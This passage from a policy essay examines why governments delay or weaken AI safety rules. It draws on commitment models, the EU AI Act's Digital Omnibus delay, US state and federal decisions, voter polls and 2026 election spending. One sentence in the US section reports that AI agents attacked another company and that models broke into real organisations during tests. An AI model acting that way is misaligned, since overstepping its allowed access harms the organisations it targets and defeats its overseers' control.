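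Commitment comes up once in their paper, when they leave taxes levied after a disaster out of their analysis, partly because such taxes may not be credible. By then firms will have stopped using the technology wherever they can, so the tax would change nothing.

They assume that people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people find out about harms only through use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 a year but has a 30 percent chance of also doing damage of 4 a year. Using it for one year has an expected value of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so a regulator who looks only one year ahead would ban it. But if a year of full use reveals whether it is harmful, she can withdraw it if it is and keep it if it isn't. The 70 percent chance of keeping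 it adds an expected 0.7 in the second year, for a total of 0.5 over two years.

The result depends on her being able to withdraw it. If she can't, the second year is also worth −0.2 on average and the total is −0.4. Gans concludes that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, but that even an optimistic regulator should slow down when adoption can't be reversed. Callander adds that the power to reverse shrinks as the industry grows. A government that wants to relax a rule in order to learn would therefore need to first secure its power to tighten it again.

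Announcing that a rule is strict and permanent would be a mistake in either model. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, similarly argues that unless the danger is very worrying, a pause makes sense only if people use it to learn about the harms.

New evidence can also create a commitment problem where there was none. Suppose officials first estimate the harm of an unsafe model at 12, and better tests lower the estimate to 6. The rule is still worth having, since safety costs only 2. But the state would no longer carry out its threat, and developers who read the same tests would know this, which could weaken the rule.

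### Lobbying and the industry's growing power

When the harm is 12, an honest state blocks the model. But if the minister's party gains 3 in campaign support from the industry when she approves it, approval is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to her and blocking is worth 0, so she approves it. The developer foresees this and skips the safety work, so from the outside the result looks just like time inconsistency.

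The remedy is different, though. A protected commissioner who shares society's priorities calculates a net value of −2 and blocks the model. She doesn't need to count harm 1.67 times as heavily, because removing the minister's extra gain of 3 is enough. If lobbying is the main problem, the law should focus on who can reward or punish the regulator, and an unusually cautious mandate might only cause needless losses.

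The growing industry that Callander describes is a different problem, because the minister still wants to block the model but no longer has the power. A commissioner's convictions don't help either if the industry has enough votes in the legislature to take away her powers.

### Racing other countries

Suppose two countries each choose strict or lax rules, and a country gains by being the only lax one. These invented numbers show what one of them, the home country, gets in each case. The rival faces the same choice.

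| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Home is strict | 8 | 3 |
| Home is lax | 9 | 4 |

The home country does better with lax rules whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore choose lax rules and get 4 each, although each would get 8 if both were strict. This is a coordination problem, not time inconsistency. The home country would also choose lax rules in advance, so there is no promise it wants to make but can't keep.

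An insulated agency that held the home country to strict rules would leave it worse off, with 3 instead of 4, while the rival would get 9. The solution is an agreement in which each country can verify the other's compliance, and no domestic agency can create one by itself.

The conclusion changes if being the only lax country is worth 7 instead of 9, perhaps because accidents spread across borders or because a short lead brings little benefit. Then a country that expects its rival to be strict prefers to be strict too, and an agency that makes the home country's strictness believable can persuade the rival to be strict. Supporters of insulation who hope that other governments will match the rules are assuming these payoffs.

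*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers who cut corners move faster but risk losing everything. The results below assume that cutting corners makes them 1.5 times as fast and that winning matters far more than anything earned along the way. When the risk of losing everything is between 33 and 78 percent, all the racers would be better off working safely, but competition pushes them into taking the risk. Above 78 percent they work safely without a rule. Below 33 percent the gains from speed outweigh the danger, so a rule against risk-taking does more harm than good. The percentages come from a very simple model, but they show that evidence of a race is not enough to justify a strict rule.

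Their later work applies better to an agreement between rivals than to a domestic agency. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can pledge to one another to work safely, and only those who break a pledge can be punished. Either the rival or an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, can punish them. In the model, pledges reduced unsafe work where it was harmful without discouraging useful risks elsewhere, whereas punishing every risk-taker sometimes left society worse off.

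### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic went through something similar as a company. In its first safety policy, from September 2023, it promised to pause developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The promise applied whatever other companies did. Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026.

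Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from the more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic also promises to follow those recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

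This looks like the race in the table, but Anthropic gave other reasons too. It said its tests couldn't settle whether some models had crossed the danger thresholds, so it had only a weak case for asking others to act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could not achieve some of the safeguards it might one day need, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services.

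The timing doesn't quite fit a broken promise either. Anthropic conceded that it had not yet faced a situation in which it paused and others raced ahead. It withdrew the pledge before having to sacrifice anything for it, perhaps because it could see that it wouldn't keep its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

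Stronger protections inside Anthropic, such as a committee that the chief executive couldn't overrule, would have left it with the same choice. A national regulator could do more, because OpenAI, Google and several other leading rivals are also American. One federal rule would end the race among these companies, though it would not bind Chinese developers. Anthropic itself says that third parties should govern all the relevant developers, and that countries should harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom.

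### Rules that let developers trust one another

Developers may also have trouble keeping promises to each other, and a government rule can help. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in medicine. The builder raises the product to some level of safety, the specialist can raise it further, and they share revenue that grows with its final safety. Each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

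If the builder and the specialist split the revenue equally and there are no rules, the builder raises safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it further to 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.19. If the government requires only the specialist to reach 0.4, the builder can skip safety work entirely, because the law will make the specialist reach 0.4 without it. The builder's profit then rises to 0.20, and the product's safety falls to 0.4. Laufer and colleagues proved that in every version of this simple game where the two share revenue, some weak rule of this kind lowers safety.

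Rules for both companies do much better. If the builder must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each earns 0.25. A private promise couldn't have achieved this, because once the builder had done its part, the specialist would earn 0.31 by stopping at 0.75 and only 0.25 by going on to 1. The builder would foresee this and do less. Laufer and colleagues call the regulation a commitment device and suggest this may be why some firms ask for it.

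The model, though, assumes the government's credibility, which is the hardest part of the case for insulation. The regulator announces its minimum standards at the start and never revises them. If the specialist expected a waiver of its standard, it would stop at 0.75, and if both companies expected waivers, safety would be back at 0.5. A government that retreated only partly, by scrapping the builder's standard and cutting the specialist's to 0.4, would get less safety than one that had no rules.

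### Telling the cases apart

The most useful way to tell why a government relaxed a rule is to ask what rule it wants for the next model. A time-inconsistent government still wants developers to believe the strict rule will hold, because its payoff is 8 when they do, whereas a government in a race wants the rule only if its rival accepts one too.

| Reason for relaxing | Does the government still want the strict rule for future models? | What else the record should show |
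|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | Yes | Waivers come after developers have spent their money, with no new evidence on harm; developers do less safety work as they come to expect waivers |
| New evidence | No, it wants a different rule | Officials publish the evidence, and tighten the rule when results are bad |
| Lobbying | It may say so | Exemptions suit the companies with the most access to ministers |
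| Industry's growing power | Yes, but it can't get it through | Attempts to enforce or renew the rule fail more often as the industry grows |
| Race between countries | Only if the rival has one too | Relaxation follows a rival's move, and officials offer to restore the rule in return for an agreement |

Officials' explanations are a poor guide to why a rule was relaxed, since a minister who is repaying a donor will cite new evidence or competition with China. Developers' behaviour before the decision is harder to fake. If companies cut their safety work well before release when a waiver becomes more likely, the government's promise is affecting their behaviour as the theory requires. If they do the same amount of work whatever they expect, they are responding to something else, such as lawsuits or their customers, and making the promise more credible would change little.

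## Have governments relaxed their AI safety rules?

The European Union provides the clearest test of whether governments keep their promises on AI. It wrote its deadlines into law, and an official publicly refused to postpone them, but the EU then postponed the largest set six days before they fell due. The American record is more mixed, because presidents, governors and state legislatures have made conflicting decisions.

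### The deadline of 2 August 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act facing an uncertain future* (2025) explained that the first bans and a duty to teach staff about AI took effect on 2 February 2025, and that duties on developers of general-purpose models would follow on 2 August 2025. Most of the work for ordinary businesses would come a year later, with the rules for "high-risk" systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Examples include software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Companies have to manage the risks, keep records and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. The rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and toys were due to apply from August 2027.

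Pinsent Masons (2025) reports that by mid-2025 the Polish government had drafted proposals for "stopping the clock" on the AI rules, as the EU had already done with its rules on companies' environmental and social reporting. On 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, warning that unclear and overlapping rules could damage Europe's position in the global AI race (Agence Europe, *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*).

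Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered the next day that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", because the deadlines were set in law. He was less firm elsewhere in the transcript, the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He also mentioned a package of simplifications due later that year. A journalist then reminded him that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had just told Politico that the Commission would decide on a pause the following month, depending on the progress of technical standards. She had also said that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. Regnier did not contradict her, and said the standards "will be ready when they will be ready".

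In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's programme, called for a pause on the high-risk rules. Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reported that a Commission official, Yvo Volman, told members of the European Parliament the following week that an "overall moratorium" was "not on the table". Eight weeks later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to delay the high-risk rules and simplify other parts of the Act. Volman had ruled out only a general moratorium, so he had not strictly misled anyone, but a company that took the July statement as a promise that the August 2026 deadline would hold was mistaken.

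The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, failed to agree in April 2026, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over products that other EU safety laws already cover. The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May and meant to adopt it before the old deadline. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

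The original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption, while the law that delayed it took eight months. Such laws need the approval of Parliament and of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. That should make them hard to change, but the approaching deadline let anyone who wanted a delay argue for acting quickly.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

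| | Part of the AI Act | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Stand-alone high-risk systems (hiring, credit, biometrics) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Moved | High-risk AI in products (medical devices, toys, lifts) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Moved | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Simplified | Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
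| Simplified | Lighter paperwork and lower maximum fines | Small and medium-sized companies | Somewhat larger companies too |
| Simplified | AI in machinery | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly | Machinery law takes over, with equivalent requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Did not move | Duties on general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | The same |
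| Added | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | From 2 December 2026 |
| Added | AI Office's powers over systems that a developer builds on its own model | Less detailed | Inspections, binding commitments and daily penalties |

Most of the delayed duties do not deal with frontier AI. The duty to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models kept its original dates. The Omnibus changed only details of the rules for general-purpose models, such as how the Commission approves codes of practice. A frontier developer gains from the delay mainly when it also sells a high-risk product, such as a hiring tool. So the EU's record up to December 2026 offers little support for the claim that governments give way on frontier safety, although it is some evidence of how they treat deadlines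 in general.

The EU has relaxed a duty that was already in force. Companies had been required since February 2025 to ensure that their staff understand AI, but they no longer have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The change is small, but it affected every company that uses AI professionally. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site, therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

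The delay will last longer than 16 months for some systems. Under both the old and the new text, a high-risk system that goes on sale before the rules start is exempt until its maker significantly changes its design. The legislators clarified that the exemption covers the type and model, so the maker may keep selling new copies. A company that first sells a CV-screening program in November 2027 could go on selling it into the 2030s without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the old date, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Software changes often, so many products will probably lose the exemption within a few years, but companies now have a reason to launch before December 2027 and avoid large redesigns afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

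### Late standards or competitive pressure

The legislators' official reason for the delay was that companies could not comply on time at a reasonable cost. The Act's requirements are general, and technical standards turn them into specific tests and documents. A company that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without standards, each company must decide for itself how much accuracy or record-keeping is enough, and may get it wrong.

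The standards were late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write them, took what they called the exceptional step of letting drafts skip the formal vote if an earlier consultation went well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The first standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first in a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. It gained legal effect as a harmonised standard only on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). Under the old timetable, the high-risk rules would have started ten weeks earlier, with most of the set still missing.

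Missing standards can justify a short delay in enforcing safety rules but not a long one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a kind of high-risk system causes 3 units of harm a year until its makers comply, and complying costs 4 units with standards and 9 without them. If the government enforces the rules immediately, the total is 9. If it waits a year for standards, the total is 3 units of harm plus 4 of compliance costs, or 7, so it is right to wait. If it waits two years, the total is 10, which is worse than enforcing at once. With these numbers, a delay is justified only if it is shorter than 20 months.

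The EU's 16-month delay roughly matches Virkkunen's idea of a year after the standards, since the new start date of 2 December 2027 is 14 months after the first standard took effect in October 2026. The Commission's original proposal was more closely tied to its stated reason for the delay. The rules for stand-alone systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the date. Under the Commission's plan, if it had confirmed in December 2026 that everything was ready, the rules would have started in June 2027. A fixed date is easier for companies to plan around, but the delay is the same however quickly the standards arrive.

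Governments were partly responsible for the lateness. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and several member states had not named their enforcement bodies, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Governments could therefore help cause a delay by doing nothing, though there is no sign that any of them did so on purpose. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, blames the delay on the scale of the task and on disputes over working methods and participation rules among the hundreds of experts who write the standards.

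The EU may instead have broken its promise because it feared falling behind. Late standards cannot explain why it softened the duty to train staff, reduced the information companies must register or let larger companies qualify for lower fines. Legislators said these changes were mainly meant to reduce the burden on companies, and cited competitiveness and innovation for other changes. One of Parliament's lead negotiators said Europe had to make it easier to build AI if it wanted to become an "AI continent", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

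But the companies got much less than they had asked for. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only gained time. If the EU had simply given in to industry, it would probably have cut the high-risk duties themselves, and would have had little reason to add bans or strengthen the AI Office.

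The chief executives also wanted to pause the rules for general-purpose models. The code of practice that shows developers how to comply with those rules was also late. It was due by May 2025 and came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began, but the Commission kept to the start date. Companies had put pressure on both sets of rules, yet only the set that still lacked its technical guidance was delayed. This favours the official explanation that the missing guidance caused the delay.

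It doesn't settle the matter, because the two sets of rules apply to different companies. The high-risk rules affect banks, manufacturers and employers all over Europe, while the rules for the most capable models apply to a handful of developers, most of them American. European governments had more reason to listen to the first group. The most likely explanation is that late standards made some delay reasonable, and that pressure from business affected how long it was and led to the simplifications.

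### What companies learned from the delay

Companies that had prepared for the August 2026 deadline spent money to be ready on time. In TechRadar's *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act*, an executive of SambaNova, which sells AI computing equipment, wrote that compliance departments had been preparing for the date for most of two years. He added that banks and hospitals had already been moving in the Act's direction, so much of their work may have been worth doing anyway.

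The direct cost of complying early is modest. If two companies each need to spend €1 million on compliance and their cost of capital is 8 percent a year, the one that waits 16 months longer saves about €100,000. The early company also loses whatever it spent on requirements that the EU then dropped, and it has to compete with rivals that can sell without the extra checks until December 2027.

The larger effect is on the next deadline. Suppose preparing early costs a company 10, rushing at the last minute costs 12, and complying later after a delay costs 8. The company will wait if it thinks a delay is more likely than not. Before July 2025 few companies had much reason to think so, but now they have an example. If many of them wait, they will again be unready at the deadline, which gives the government a reason to delay again. This is similar to the flood plain example, in which each rescue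 makes the next one more likely.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates do not depend on the standards. The old date did not depend on them either, and it was still extended.

### Loosening and tightening in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report their safety tests to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after he took office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, so little else required developers to report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later turned the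 Biden administration's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Unlike the government in the flood plain example, Biden did not change his mind once developers had acted on his promise. Trump had never wanted the rule, and the 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it. Someone who thinks voters should decide could see the revocation as the system working. It is also the clearest example of what supporters of insulation fear, because an election allowed a new president to remove the main federal rule on frontier models in a day, without any official having to show that the models had become safer.

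Since then the same administration has partly reversed course. In 2026 it restricted Anthropic's models, began reviewing others before release and obtained the September accord on auditors. It did all this without a statute, and most of it without a formal rule.

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to have a safety plan, the ability to shut a model down fully and yearly checks by an outside auditor. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did several Californian Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how risky their use was, and could miss smaller but equally dangerous ones.

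Newsom then asked a group of experts to study the subject, and a year after the veto he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which drew on their report. It relies on published frameworks and incident reports, and does not require audits or a shutdown capability. SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, but it still added to the safety rules already in force. The veto also did not break a promise, because developers knew that the governor might refuse to sign SB 1047 and could hardly have relied on it.

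New York came closer to relaxing its rules. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set a start date of January 2027. Technology companies and investors had lobbied for changes, and Hochul said she wanted a common standard with California. Some of the law is still stricter than California's. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

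In 2026 the states moved toward stricter rules instead. Illinois passed its law requiring annual independent audits, which California had left out of SB 53. California's legislators passed SB 813 after a summer in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during tests. A state senator had introduced the bill in early 2025, before these incidents, but they probably made it easier to pass. The Illinois audits do not start until 2028, so the industry has time to ask for a delay.

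### Pressure and evidence

| Decision | Who had pressed for it | Reason officials gave | Did the rule already apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047, September 2024 | Large developers, members of Congress | It targeted a model's size instead of its risks | No |
| Trump revokes the 2023 order, January 2025 | Republican Party, technology investors | The order held back innovation | Yes |
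| New York weakens the RAISE Act, December 2025 | Technology companies and investors | A common standard with California | No |
| EU delays its high-risk rules, July 2026 | European companies, several governments | Standards and national authorities were late | No |

In all four cases, companies or political allies had asked for the change, and officials published no evidence that AI had turned out less dangerous than they had feared. Two of the decisions had another reason that outsiders could check. The European standards were late, and Newsom's objection led to an expert report and a law. Officials could have given the same reasons for the other two decisions even if the danger had grown.

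The count overstates the effect of pressure, because companies press for weaker rules nearly all the time and often fail. The EU kept the dates for its rules on general-purpose models, Newsom signed SB 53 over opposition from Meta and some large investors, and the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the proposed moratorium on state laws. Four cases are also too few to support a percentage.

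The last column may matter more, because three of the four decisions concerned rules that had not yet taken effect. Apart from the Biden order, most rules already in force have survived, including SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models. Rules seem most vulnerable after they are passed but before they take effect, when companies can still say they aren't ready and no official has yet had to defend enforcing them. An insulated regulator would help less in this period if the legislature itself can move the date, as in Brussels.

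The EU's next deadline will provide better evidence. If the EU delays again even though the standards are ready well before 2 December 2027, the official explanation for the first delay will look much weaker. Enforcing the rules even if the standards are late again would show that the EU can keep an inconvenient promise. Quarterly figures on companies' compliance spending would also help. The theory predicts that spending fell after November 2025, when a delay became likely, and a survey covering only 2027 would not show that drop.

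The US government reviews new models informally and mostly in secret, so an official could relax the reviews without changing any official date or text. If the government published a list of the models it reviewed, the results and the conditions it attached to release, outsiders could check whether it became more lenient after a rival's launch or a company's complaint, or only when test results improved.

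## Who presses for weaker rules, voters or elites?

Companies or political allies had asked for all four decisions that weakened, delayed or blocked AI rules between September 2024 and July 2026. The usual argument for independent central banks starts with voters instead. Governments want a boom before an election and voters tend to reward them for one, so independence keeps both from influencing interest rates. A commission built on that model would also keep voters from influencing AI rules. If voters are the ones who want strict rules, it would insulate the regulator from the wrong people, and might still leave the president and the industry's donors with ways to press for leniency.

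### What voters say they want

In polls since 2023, most Americans have favored caution on AI. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported the first poll in the table below. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covered one that asked voters to weigh caution against competition with China, and Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) covered one that asked only about speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered one of the two polls from September 2026, and Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a survey for Politico, covered the other.

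| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023, in Vox | 1,001 Americans | Slow down AI development or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Fox News, 23–26 January 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too fast, at the right pace or too slowly? | About 60% too fast, 30% right, 6% too slowly |
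| AP-NORC, September 2026, in the Los Angeles Times | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026, in Irtafax | Over 2,000 people in each of the US, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain | Pause work on more powerful AI to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |

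In December 2025, Fox asked respondents to choose between caution and staying ahead of China, and four times as many chose caution. Support falls to about half when the choice is a pause. In the Politico poll, 44 percent of Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted a pause and 40 percent wanted to continue. Almost half of Trump's voters also said that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

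About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China.

Voters are less sure who should make the rules. When Fox asked in December, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The reported answers did not include an independent agency, so the poll does not show whether voters would trust one more. A month later, 63 percent said they had little confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

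In December 2026 Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, published its own poll as part of a series on the 2028 election. In their summary, Hashim and colleagues say voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. A slowdown could mean anything from longer tests to a halt in training, so the summary is better evidence of voters' mood than of support for a particular rule.

### Data centres, jobs and safety

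In NBC's exit poll for the November elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23 percent) or major (33 percent) factor in their vote for Congress (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

The question asked about data centres and AI together, and a voter could also call several other issues crucial. NBC also asked which of six issues, not including AI, was the most important facing the country. The economy came first with 39 percent and the state of democracy second with 33 percent, according to Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026). In Wisconsin, a Marquette poll found that data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

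The ballot measures look more decisive. On 3 November voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia tally of 46 out of 47 for the whole year. Many of the limits are narrow, such as a cap of 25 megawatts or a 180-day pause. More than half of the measures came from citizens' initiatives, so the votes mostly took place where opponents had already organised.

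Most people who oppose data centres do so for reasons that have little to do with dangerous models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in August 2026, of whom 65 percent opposed data centres in their community. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Another 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who think AI does more harm than good are more likely to oppose a data centre nearby.

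The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters* describes a poll of 2,511 working-class voters by Working Families Power, an advocacy group. In the poll, 73 percent worried that AI would eliminate American jobs, and at least 80 percent wanted the government to pay for retraining.

A politician could therefore respond to much of the anger about AI by blocking data centres, holding down electricity bills and retraining workers, and still let the testing of frontier models lapse. The polls on speed and human control are better evidence than the ballot measures that voters want strict safety rules.

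Voters in Kansas passed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). This commitment by voters binds their officials, which is the reverse of the arrangement for central banks.

### Why officials could ignore the majority

In 2023, 72 percent of Americans in the AI Policy Institute's poll wanted AI to slow down, and Congress passed no law to slow it. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains how a majority can lose like this. If an exemption from a safety rule is worth $100 million to each of five companies and costs 200 million adults $5 each, the public loses $1 billion and the companies gain half that. Each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, but each adult has little reason to give up an afternoon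 to save $5, especially since she would benefit from other people's campaigning even if she stayed at home.

Elections deter politicians from weakening popular AI safety rules only if enough people vote on the issue. Suppose 70 percent of voters want strict rules, 30 percent want light ones, and a share s of each group would change their vote over it. A politician who loosens the rules loses 70 × s percent of voters and gains 30 × s percent, for a net loss of 40 × s percentage points. If the industry's support adds 2 percentage points to her vote, she still gains votes overall by loosening the rules as long as s is below 5 percent. The size of the majority matters less than s, which political scientists call the issue's salience.

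AI policy was a low priority for voters until 2026. In December 2025 a poll of 2,257 likely voters, published by the campaign group Demand Progress, found that 81 percent of Democrats and independents and 74 percent of Republicans agreed that large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. That week Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, avoided taking a position on the Republican effort to block state AI laws and said the matter had not reached the leadership, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. The White House also felt free to act against its own voters' wishes. In one poll, 89 percent of Trump voters wanted Congress to put child safety ahead of the industry's growth, but the White House tried to stop a Utah Republican's AI transparency bill that was partly aimed at protecting children, according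 to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*.

Texas shows how this changed in 2026. Governor Greg Abbott had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some permits, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause was "in name only" and beat him. Nazzaro and Frazin's account suggests that voters can force a politician to announce a stricter rule, but someone has to check whether he enforces it.

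We cannot tell from the exit poll how large s was in November, because many people who called AI a major factor would have voted for the same party anyway. The issue may have changed some votes, since opponents of data centres in the August survey were more likely to favour Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But this does not prove that the issue caused the difference.

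### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI rules (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other technology investors | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety rules |
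| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The last row greatly overstates how effective Leading the Future was, because many of its candidates held safe seats. In South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, it spent more than $4.1 million on a Senate candidate who lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nine losses for crypto and AI committees in the first twelve competitive races called. This is only indirect evidence about AI committees, since the crypto group Fairshake alone spent $166 million.

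Leading the Future did better in the primaries, where fewer people vote. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's RAISE Act. He lost in June even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. Many other things affect a primary, but legislators elsewhere could see the risk of writing a similar law. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, believes Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding the subject.

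After the victory, OpenAI's employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, and the AI committees became much more cautious. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Donors also could not count on the winners' support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

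Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on the House and Senate races (Semblen, *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*, 2026), and the two networks together accounted for about 3 percent of it. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, gave far more, at least $445 million, mainly to help Republicans. His money bought goodwill with the party in general, so nobody can say how much of it concerned AI.

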